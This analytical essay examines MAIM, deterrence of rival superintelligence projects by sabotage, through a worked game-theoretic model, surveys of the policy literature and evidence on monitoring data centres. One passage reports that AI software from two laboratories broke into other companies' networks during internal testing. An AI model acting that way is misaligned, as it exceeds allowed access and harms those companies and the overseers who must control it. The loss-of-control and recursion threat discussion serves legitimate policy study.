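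| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response destroys | The attacker's society | Mainly the AI project |
| How the threat deters | Punishment | Chiefly denial |
| How long it is meant to last | No fixed end | Some years, until states can check on one another |

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) requires weapons that survive a first strike, while Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires projects that remain open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution, because rivals would disrupt a project as soon as they saw it as an imminent threat. "Mutual" means that each side's project is exposed to the other, and a state could sabotage its rival without having been attacked itself. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption, although the usual term is prevention, and compare it with American action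 against Iran's nuclear programme.

The comparison with Iran supports only part of Hendrycks and Khoja's case. It shows that a powerful state may act against a programme it fears. But they describe the American effort as "ongoing" in September 2025, and if the expectation of being stopped had made Iran give up, the United States would not have needed to act repeatedly.

A threat of denial is easier to believe than a threat of punishment, but it does less harm if carried out. In George's inequality, the state to be deterred is now the one building the AI. If it risks only its project, its costs and risks (C + R) are small compared with the benefit (B) of permanent dominance. If B were 99 times C + R, the builder would be deterred only if it thought sabotage more than 99 per cent likely and certain to work.

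Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that a state that gives up its AI programme ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so it might as well try. David Abecassis doubts that sabotage would hurt a determined rival enough to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state that raced anyway, because the state would have to spend money on protection that could have gone into research, and it might choose a less dangerous path than recursion. They also think that in practice no state would insist on racing whatever the consequences if it expected sabotage.

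The critics' objection is strongest if rivals threaten all advanced AI. If they threaten only a recursion, a state that holds back keeps its ordinary AI industry, while one that goes ahead may lose the data centres that industry uses. Distinguishing destabilizing projects from ordinary services therefore prevents mistakes and also gives the builder a reason not to attempt a recursion.

### Where to draw the line

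Several critics say that MAIM has no red lines, or clear thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is one. They say disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation by itself. Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that inspection could in any case support earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety.

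Proponents also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. A threat to attack when "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) arrives would be too vague, but states could start with a rough line and clarify it in continuing talks.

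The power grid example is of limited help. Anyone who shuts down a country's electricity knows they have done something drastic, but a laboratory that hands a little more of its research to AI each month may pass from assisted research to recursion without any one decision that its managers would recognise as crossing a line. Deterrence is also not the only reason nobody has shut down the American grid. Hendrycks himself mentioned another in the interview, that the American and Chinese economies depend heavily on each other.

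### Agreement and disagreement with the forecasts

Proponents of MAIM consider an AI race no less dangerous than *AI 2027* does. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a US Manhattan Project for superintelligence, a government-led push to win a lasting monopoly, would typically end in "extreme escalation". They argue that even a project that stayed under control and fell short of superintelligence could lead to this, because China would treat the attempt as hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and write that if states are rational and don't cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable".

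They also say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. China is in a similar position in *AI 2027* by late 2027, when its cyberattacks barely slow OpenBrain and it considers going to war. On this view, a state that can still disable a rival's project has less reason to go to war.

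The newsletter by Hendrycks and colleagues and *AI 2027* differ on whether common knowledge of the threat would stop the race beforehand. Common knowledge means that every government knows what the others would do, and knows that the others know it too. The newsletter argues that the threat of intervention alone could be enough to deter. In *AI 2027*, this knowledge never forms because neither government makes a clear threat in time. Proponents of MAIM can therefore read the story as showing what happens when nobody follows their advice.

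The forecasters' story also suggests why governments might not follow it. Laboratories keep their best models secret, the decisive months pass quickly, and the leading state expects to gain more from winning than from an agreement. To change this, the trailing state would have to threaten sabotage while the leader could still turn back without losing much. It is harder to persuade officials to risk a confrontation over a technology that does not yet exist than over one that is nearly finished, but by then the leader has more reason to press on.

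Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, so threatening to sabotage it would be self-defence. They admit that few people see it that way yet, but they expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. By the time governments accepted MAD, however, they had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Unless something comparable happens with AI, a state whose training run fails under attack may well regard the saboteur as the aggressor.

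### The case for the best available option

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race to superintelligence creates the risk of conflict with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's measures would make the race less volatile. In their view, critics who warn of premature attacks or poor visibility are describing problems with the race itself. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that the alternative is a secret, heavily fortified race in which rivals would panic because they could neither see a project nor stop it.

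The comparison is persuasive when the alternative is a race in which nobody communicates, but less so when it is a negotiated halt, which many people would prefer to both. Hendrycks and Khoja say that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect cheating and prevent it from succeeding. Sabotage would prevent cheating from succeeding, and the fear of it would give governments a reason to allow inspections. Agreements that states could enforce would follow. But inspection is supposed to make the threat safe, and the threat has to come first to make governments accept inspection. Until inspections began, states would rely on spies to decide what to attack.

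MAIM is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to deterrence they can verify. Hendrycks and colleagues look further ahead, to a time when AI has made many countries richer and relations have eased. States could then begin a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, tolerate very little risk, and negotiate beforehand how to share the benefits. Until then, Hendrycks expects countries to keep competing in robotics, chips and drones.

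## The assumptions that separate the two accounts, in a worked model

*AI 2027* and proponents of MAIM differ over whether the prospect of sabotage makes racing a bad bet. A small model can show what the answer depends on. Its numbers are all invented to illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for the United States or China.

### Two decisions

One state decides whether to race for dominance. Its rival then decides whether to attack the project. Seven quantities settle both decisions:

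- G is what the racing state gains if it succeeds, and C is what it loses if the rival disables its project.
- v is the probability that the rival sees the project in time, and s is the probability that an attack then stops it.
- L is the rival's stake, meaning what it loses if the race succeeds.
- a is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and R is what the victim's retaliation costs the attacker.

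If the rival is willing to attack, the project fails with probability v × s. On average, racing is then worth

(1 − vs)G − vsC

Holding back is worth nothing, so racing pays as long as v × s is below G/(G + C). This is George's inequality again, with the loss of the project as the builder's only cost. If G is 100 and C is 20, the rival needs a better than 83 per cent chance of stopping the project to deter the builder. If v and s are equal, each must be above 91 per cent.

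The rival attacks if the loss it expects to prevent, sL, exceeds the retaliation it expects to suffer, aR.

An attack stops a project only if the owner can't recover before the lost time matters, so s depends on recovery time and on the lead. R includes anything the victim might do in return, up to war. The model assumes that a race succeeds if nobody interrupts it.

### Five cases

In all five cases G is 100, C is 20 and L is 100.

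| Situation | v | s | a | R | Does the rival attack a race? | Racing is worth | Holding back is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable sabotage | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 40 | Yes | −8.3 | 0 |
| Unreliable sabotage | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | Yes | 64 | 0 |
| Unreliable sabotage, harsh retaliation | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 120 | No | 100 | 0 |
| Reliable sabotage, harsh and certain retaliation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 120 | No | 100 | 0 |
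| Reliable sabotage, frequent false alarms | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 40 | Yes | −8.3 | −9.5 |

Proponents of MAIM expect sabotage to be reliable. In that case, the race fails about 90 per cent of the time, and the threat is believable because by attacking, the rival avoids a loss of 95 and takes on a loss of 20. The state therefore doesn't race, and the rival doesn't attack. But a small drop in s, from 0.95 to 0.87, would make racing worthwhile again.

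With unreliable sabotage, the race fails only 30 per cent of the time, so the state races. The rival attacks anyway, because it expects to save 50 and lose 20 by doing so. The forecasts describe this case. In *AI 2027* the two governments can follow each other's progress fairly well, so sabotage is unreliable there more because attacks often fail (low s) than because the rival misses projects (low v). Even if the rival saw every project in time, racing would still be worth 40 if attacks worked half the time.

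If the damage from retaliation rises to 120, the racer still races but the rival no longer attacks, because it would expect to lose 60 by attacking and save only 50. China's restraint towards OpenBrain in *AI 2027* may have a similar explanation.

An attack that nearly always works can also fail to deter. If the victim is certain to identify the attacker and retaliation would inflict a loss of 120, the rival would lose 120 to save 95. The racing state can work this out too, so the threat isn't credible. Missile strikes fit this case best, because nobody could doubt that an attack had happened. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to deterrence, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on ballistic attacks alone and become dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from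 RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI, argues that MAIM's threat isn't credible even today, because neither country could hit the necessary targets without using nuclear weapons.

False alarms undermine deterrence in a different way. Suppose the rival wrongly judges a restrained state to be dangerous half the time and attacks it. The expected loss from restraint is then 0.5 × 0.95 × 20, or 9.5. The threat of attack still gives racing an expected loss of 8.3, but restraint is now worse. With these numbers, racing becomes the better choice once the rival misjudges a restrained state more than about 44 per cent of the time.

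Even a careful rival can make such mistakes. If it would lose 20 by attacking and save 95 if the project is dangerous, it expects to gain by attacking whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 21 per cent. If it would lose 60 by attacking, it would wait until it was 63 per cent sure. Untraceable sabotage that does the attacker little harm therefore makes the threat believable, but it also makes the rival quick to act on a suspicion. MAIM's proponents rely on the first effect and need good intelligence or inspection to counter the second.

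The suspected state can also try to limit its rival's suspicion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries even if it gained a decisive advantage. The paper considers this very hard if adversaries are already sure of the worst. If they are uncertain, which it regards as more realistic, reassurance might keep their concern below the level at which they would start a preventive conflict. In the model, that means keeping the rival's suspicion under 21 per cent.

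### The dangerous region

The worst combination is sabotage that is worth doing but too unreliable to deter. Suppose the rival sees 95 per cent of projects in time (v = 0.95) and attacking lowers its payoff by 20. It then leaves the project alone when s, the chance that an attack succeeds, is below 0.2, and its threat deters when s is above about 0.88. Between those values, the race goes ahead and the rival attacks. If the rival sees only 60 per cent of projects in time, its threat won't deter even if attacks always succeed.

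Better sabotage can therefore make matters worse before it makes them better. A state that raises s from 0.1 to 0.5 gains a reason to attack but not a deterrent. With these numbers, the stabilizing measures that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would have to achieve most of their aim before sabotage became a deterrent. If they fell short, governments would be in the situation the forecasts describe, with better means of sabotage.

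A harsher threat could make up for unreliable sabotage, but it would have to be much harsher. If sabotage stops a race 30 per cent of the time, the racing state would have to lose more than 233 when stopped, over twice what it hoped to gain from dominance. Losing a project could hardly do that much damage. The rival would therefore have to threaten cities, armies or the economy, which is deterrence by punishment, and it could then expect retaliation on a similar scale.

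### Time to react

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, discuss nearly the same quantities without assigning them values. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI by international agreement. One of their four scenarios is "Threat of Sabotage", in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to interfere with one another's projects. They treat MAIM as a version of this scenario.

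In Barnett and Scher's account, stability depends on how well countries can see each other's AI progress, how well they can sabotage it, and the breakout time, which is how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Rivals must detect the advance and respond within that time. In the worked model, breakout time is part of v, because a project that the rival sees too late counts as unseen. Barnett and Scher think visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably high as long as leading models need many thousands of advanced chips. If a little extra training on an existing model were enough to reach a dangerous level, rivals might get no useful warning.

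AI that can automate AI research might also make breakout times very short, even for a country with few chips. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could lengthen them by dismantling data centres or chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Countries might even have to delete their most capable systems, though this would be hard to verify. These changes would bring the regime close to the agreed halt that Barnett and Scher prefer.

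Barnett and Scher also point out that projects must be secure enough to keep out terrorists and other non-state thieves, but vulnerable enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Improving security lowers both v and s, so ordinary precautions move a project toward the dangerous region.

They rate the risk of war as high under both a Threat of Sabotage regime and an American national race, and as low under a halt. These ratings are judgements by people who favour a halt, but their reasons are sound enough. They doubt that world leaders would actually order attacks on rival projects, and they can't say whether the attacks would stay limited.

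*Refining MAIM*, another MIRI essay, discusses the earlier idea of a moratorium that its members would enforce by airstrike. The idea assumes there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can monitor and interrupt early enough to prevent AI smarter than humans. MAIM needs such a level too. Without one, v has no clear meaning, because the rival doesn't know what to look for.

### How much certainty deterrence needs

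The 83 per cent threshold is high partly because holding back is worth nothing in the worked model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of agreements to limit AI, has a much lower requirement. In that model, a country that secretly breaks an agreement has w months to pull ahead. Monitors produce findings at a rate of m per month, so they catch the country in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the race resumes on contested terms. Otherwise, the country pulls ahead.

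In that model, the trailing country's window is initially 12 months. Deterrence requires about 0.032 findings a month, or roughly one every two and a half years. At that rate, the monitors catch a cheat only 32 per cent of the time. With a three-month window, deterrence would require four times as many findings a month.

Such a low chance can be enough because keeping the agreement is worth a lot. The invented model gives the same result if holding back is worth K rather than nothing, because vs then has to exceed only (G − K)/(G + C) to deter racing. If K is 62, a 32 per cent chance of failure deters a state from racing for a prize of 100. Sparing ordinary AI services, as MAIM's proponents advise, would raise K.

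Deterrence in this sense only means that cheating brings no gain on average. A government that cheats anyway, out of fear or overconfidence, still has a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it. To cut that to 10 per cent, monitors would need six times as many findings. Even when monitoring is good enough, and its cost low enough, for both countries to accept it, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. A race by both remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by stopping alone.

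### Whether each state would rather race

Holding back may also have a negative payoff if the rival races in the meantime. Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine this problem in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant the two premises behind calls for an American race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. They argue that the same premises make racing self-defeating, because rivals would have reason to attack, the rapid progress needed for such an advantage would make the AI harder to control, and whoever controlled the AI at home could overwhelm democratic checks.

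Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so and to race if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. Their illustration gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The other two payoffs, 2 and 0, fit the argument only if a state that races alone gets 2 and the one that holds back gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same, which is why they believe that verification need not be close to perfect.

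This conclusion depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, the required trust would rise from 11 to 50 per cent. If it were more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

One reason a lone racer might do badly is that its rival attacks. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a significant risk of great-power war. Its nuclear-armed adversaries might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, which they think unlikely given the project's scale. Or China might believe it could win, which requires a dangerously close race with no time for safety. In the model, hiding lowers v, while ignorance or confidence lowers the stake L China believes it has.

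Katzke and Futerman also explain why a cautious government might attack a nuclear power. It could hope to limit the fighting by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and it would know that the victim also wanted to avoid nuclear war. If such an attack could destroy enough infrastructure to erase the American lead, the risk might look better than permanent insecurity. A non-nuclear option might make an attack more likely because the attacker would expect a milder response. In the model this is a low aR, the condition that makes MAIM's threat credible. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how often an attack would succeed, so their explanation of why rivals would attack is stronger than their case that the expectation of attack would prevent the race.

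Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, give an exact condition for which game the states are playing. Each of two countries chooses a careful or an accelerated path. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B, and if either country accelerates, both bear a shared risk costing c. A careful country has a probability x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating is always the better choice if

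(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger, mutual care also becomes an equilibrium, and the countries face a coordination problem. For example, if A − B is 100 and x is 0.3, a country gains 20 by accelerating, so cooperation is possible when the shared risk is above 20.

Abraham and colleagues leave sabotage out, but it would enter through x. If rivals could slow an accelerating project until x was 0.45, acceleration would gain only 5, and a much smaller shared danger would be enough to hold both countries back. Sabotage that only slows a project could therefore help to deter, which the worked model can't represent because an attack in that model either stops the race or does nothing. Both countries would still have to agree about the danger, since Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries have the same information and judge it alike.

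Once a race is under way, fear of a shared catastrophe may not restrain either side. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. If a catastrophe would hurt both equally whoever caused it, the harm appears in both payoffs and cancels out of the decision. Each player then deploys as if there were no danger, even at an expected loss, because coming second is worth almost nothing. Tan finds that a loss falling only on the player who deploys unsafely could change this. Sabotage also imposes a one-sided loss, so it wouldn't cancel out. But Tan's remedy works when the private loss reaches twice the harm from the catastrophe, and losing some data centres falls far short of that.

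*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a rivalry in which both the United States and China can choose sabotage. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in the single-round game. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation may become possible when the model includes cumulative dangers such as misuse and loss of control. The single-round result weakens the case for MAIM, because if each side does best to sabotage the other whatever the other does, restraint does not make either side safer. This is the most extreme form of the false-alarm problem.

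### What the model leaves out

The worked model allows one attack, but a rival could try again. If each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, four attempts would stop the project 94 per cent of the time, enough to deter if the rival detected 95 per cent of projects in time. But if the victim also had a 50 per cent chance of tracing each attack, it would trace at least one of the four 94 per cent of the time. The chances are also unlikely to stay independent. Barnett and Scher ask whether sabotage methods might run out as each side uses them and strengthens its defences, which would make the regime unstable in the long run.

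The model also has only two states. A third could add to the threat of sabotage, since a racing state would face two possible saboteurs. But each might leave the risk of attacking to the other, and neither would gain much by disabling the project if the other then took the lead. With more suspects, the victim would find it harder to identify the attacker and might retaliate against the wrong country.

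The stakes are the hardest part to get right, because governments act on what they believe G and L to be. A leader who thinks dominance is worth 1,000 rather than 100 will race unless the chance of failure is above 98 per cent. A rival that thinks it has little to lose won't attack even when attacking is easy, and a racing state that wrongly assumes its rival thinks this way won't expect an attack. Other disputes also change the stakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. In such a crisis each government may expect fighting whatever it does about AI, so fear of retaliation for another cyberattack would restrain it less.

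## Can a rival see a dangerous project in time?

In the worked model, v stood for the chance that a rival sees a dangerous project in time. To do so, a government has to learn that a large data centre exists, what its owner is doing with it, and whether the work has gone far enough to be worth attacking. Outsiders are now fairly good at finding large data centres, but much worse at learning what they are used for and how far the work has gone.

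### Finding the buildings

Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks large AI data centres using mostly public evidence, so a government with its own spy satellites should know at least as much. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports or social media posts and then look for it on satellite photographs. They can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of outdoor or rooftop cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

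The researchers can also roughly estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment. They count the units, use their dimensions and fans to estimate how much heat each can remove, and from that work out how much electrical power the computing hardware could use. If they know or can guess the type of chip, they can then estimate how many there are. Their power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, but some errors have been larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

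American sites take the top three places in the November 2026 ranking in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The table's two Chinese sites are both in Inner Mongolia, and each has its own Epoch AI page, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Site | Estimated IT power | Owner or user, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, US | 1,037 MW | Anthropic and Amazon |
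| Colossus 2, US | 946 MW | SpaceX |
| Stargate Abilene, US | 824 MW | OpenAI |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | 221 MW | ByteDance ("speculative") |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | Huawei owns the chips |

Electrical power is an imperfect measure of computing capacity. Horinger has about 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power, but its Huawei chips give it only 7 per cent of the computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A rival that judged by power alone would overestimate Horinger's computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

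Large sites take so long to build that a rival should have plenty of notice. At Horinger, photographs show land clearing in October 2023, and Epoch AI judges that the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. The same steps took about 15 months at the VNET site. The press sometimes gives even earlier warning. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites Bloomberg's reports of a planned site of about one gigawatt that could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has not confirmed the plan.

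Much of the world's AI computing capacity is still missing from the public record. Epoch AI estimated that in December 2026 its database covered 46 per cent of it, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. The researchers choose to leave out most older sites, but they also find it hard to spot sites below 100 megawatts, which could together hold a lot of capacity, and many local governments don't publish permits. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. For now, a state that wanted to hide computing power might do so in ordinary-looking buildings.

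Photographs can show that a data centre does not match its owner's promises or permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a company's promise that its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would be running by the third quarter of 2025. In August 2025, part of the main building was still bare foundation. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

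In the Memphis case, outsiders enforced a limit on an AI site. This worked because the limit applied to large objects that anyone could count from above, and the analyst doesn't claim the same for anything indoors. Ordinary satellite photographs show construction well but ongoing activity poorly, and they are a bad way to find a data centre unless someone has already guessed its location.

### What goes on inside

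Satellite photographs can sometimes show that a building is running, because spinning fans leave coloured smears and cooling towers give off visible vapour. Epoch AI used such signs to help date when Horinger's buildings began operating, and in one case it used cars parked outside. These signs do not show what the chips are computing. At the VNET site, Epoch AI names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the probable user but marks this as speculative. The users of American sites can also be hard to identify, because the contracts under which AI companies rent computing power are often secret.

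Knowing who uses a data centre would not tell a rival what it is being used for, either. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data centre to experiment on models, train them and serve customers. The recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear would consist largely of many copies of a finished model doing research, which from outside would look much like the same model answering customers' questions. The company would not have to build anything, so the year or more of warning that construction provides would already have passed.

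A project that advances through better algorithms gives rivals even less to photograph. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that proponents of MAIM focus too much on chips, computing power and data centres, and that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

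The R1 model is good evidence that a government can misjudge a rival's efficiency. It is weaker evidence that a government would miss a bid for dominance, because DeepSeek was catching up with American companies and published the result itself. Developers trying to pull ahead in secret would probably attract more attention from spies, but they would also try harder to avoid detection.

Spies and company insiders could fill much of the gap. In *AI 2027*, China relies on them until August 2027. Arnold thinks China has the easier task. The United States has many laboratories with lax security, while leading Chinese firms work closely with a state that can watch its citizens with few restrictions. The United States learns something from the models that Chinese companies release openly, but these show only what the companies were willing to publish.

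American companies also reveal much about themselves. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026) recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their software had broken into other companies' networks during internal testing. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A foreign intelligence service could learn from such episodes what a laboratory's models can do and how worried its staff are. But the companies disclosed the break-ins after they happened, and had been surprised by them. A rival could hardly expect to foresee what the developers missed with full access to their own systems.

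### Missed projects and false alarms

Arnold argues that poor visibility can make deterrence fail in two ways. A state may miss a dangerous project, perhaps because its spies overlook a powerful new model design, and the rival then reaches superintelligence unopposed. A state may also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is pulling ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. The United States then sabotages the project, and China retaliates.

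A government that acts on weak signs will tend to miss fewer dangerous projects but attack more harmless ones. How many more harmless projects it attacks depends on how rare the dangerous ones are.

Suppose that analysts watch 20 large foreign data centres, one of which is running a recursion. A warning sign appears at the dangerous site 90 per cent of the time and at each harmless site 10 per cent of the time. On average the sign will appear at 0.9 dangerous sites and 1.9 harmless ones, so a site that shows it has only a 32 per cent chance of being dangerous. That is still above the 21 per cent at which the rival in the worked model gains by attacking, so the rival would attack, and about two times in three it would hit a harmless site. If the sign appeared at only 2 per cent of harmless sites, the chance that a suspect site was dangerous would rise to 70 per cent. An intelligence service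 that wants to avoid false alarms therefore needs a sign that harmless projects almost never show. Rapid growth in computing power is a poor candidate because all the leading companies are growing rapidly.

Uncertainty also gives each side a reason to attack first. Arnold describes a government reasoning that its rival will attack if it thinks the government is close to superintelligence, so the government should attack first. The rival can work this out too, so both may have reason to attack even if neither is close to superintelligence.

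Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to spread false information that makes its project look less advanced, and thinks AI could make this deception more effective. A rival that discovers the lie has reason to distrust every later sign of restraint. The rival could respond by spying more, but the target can't easily tell whether the spies are looking for a recursion or stealing research.

### The Chinese ship

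In 2026 a false alarm between the United States and China nearly led to the use of force. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

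Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

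The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the story rests on four anonymous sources. The other press accounts all repeat CNN's. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which is a guess about what China would have done.

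If the account is right, this case was easier to judge than an AI project would be. Nuclear weapons components are a familiar danger, the ship had a manifest, and a search would have settled the question. The analyst still got it wrong, and the official format made a chatbot's guess look like checked intelligence. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that American agencies have no single standard for verifying what their AI tools produce. An analyst judging a foreign laboratory would have much more and much vaguer evidence to summarise, and so more reason to use a chatbot.

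On the other hand, people caught the mistake in time. A boarding takes many people and some hours to prepare, which gives somebody a chance to ask where the information came from. Covert sabotage of a data centre would involve fewer people, and the attacker might never learn of a mistake, because they would see a training run fail and have no cargo to inspect afterwards.

### Where the line lies

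Even perfect information about a project would not help a government that didn't know what to look for. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* sets three conditions for a red line. The builder must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing the line, and the rival must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly.

MIRI doubts that the line proposed by MAIM's proponents, fully automated AI research, meets these conditions. The step from acceptable use, such as AI that writes software by itself, to a decisive advantage may be very short. A developer can also approach the line in small steps, none of which looks serious enough to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, brings other problems. New models improve broadly, so a better programming model is probably also a better AI researcher, even if nobody intended it. Developers can't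 predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can keep improving a model after its main training ends. An outside government would have to track all this from a distance.

Delaney makes a similar objection and adds that a state could advance in small physical steps, by gradually enlarging its data centres and training runs. He also gives the best counterexample. No NATO country has announced exactly what a Russian jet would have to do to be shot down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if incursions carried no risk. A rival's threat could restrain an AI project in the same way.

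The comparison with air defense works for the builder, who may hold back because it doesn't know where the limit is. It is less useful for the state making the threat. An air force may be unsure when to fire, but it can see the aircraft on radar and knows what it is, while a government watching a foreign laboratory may not know whether a dangerous project exists.

A government can also have the facts about a rival's project and not recognise the danger. Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. He is unsure partly because many influential people in China don't think today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could follow American progress closely and still be taken by surprise.

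MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, both of which outsiders can see and count, as Epoch AI's work shows. MIRI admits that such a line would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also need constant revision or very firm resolve, because the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a limit set at the size of today's largest site would be less than a fifth of the size of the largest one in two years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, also proposes a direct agreement to halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI.

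### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

Hendrycks and Khoja list Arnold's objection among the problems with the AI race rather than with MAIM. They are partly right, because a government that knew nothing of MAIM would still worry about what a rival was building.

A sabotage policy might still change what a state does about this worry. A state that has prepared sabotage, told its officials when to use it and promised to carry it out is more likely to attack because of a misreading than one that has to improvise. The threat also gives the builder a reason to hide its project. MAIM's proponents want states to agree on openness for this reason, so their defence of the policy depends on openness as well as the threat. With the threat alone, rivals would probably see less of each other's projects than in a race where nobody expected sabotage.

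Their reply to Abecassis, that most projections have a recursion taking months or years, also applies to Arnold. He has in mind the much faster takeoff, over minutes, hours or days, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014. Delaney broadly agrees with their reply, although he allows that an unexpected breakthrough could surprise China. Nobody has evidence from a real recursion, and the projections rest on guesses about how much faster automated research would go.

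Even a recursion lasting months may leave rivals little time to respond. If progress sped up tenfold, as Hendrycks and colleagues assume, and a rival took two months to notice and another month to decide to attack, the project would already have made thirty months of progress at the old pace. Whether that is too late depends on how close the project was to a decisive advantage when the recursion began. A recursion lasting years would give rivals more time, but Delaney points out that a slow enough takeoff may not produce a decisive advantage, and then there would be little reason to attack. The reply is strongest for takeoffs slow enough to allow a response but fast enough to produce a decisive advantage.

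### Inspection

If spying and satellites can't show what a data centre is doing, the owner could let outsiders check. But using the threat of sabotage to win inspections is circular, as MIRI points out, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line that the state can't yet monitor. MIRI thinks the way out would be to threaten assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI until the rival opened its sites, but states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

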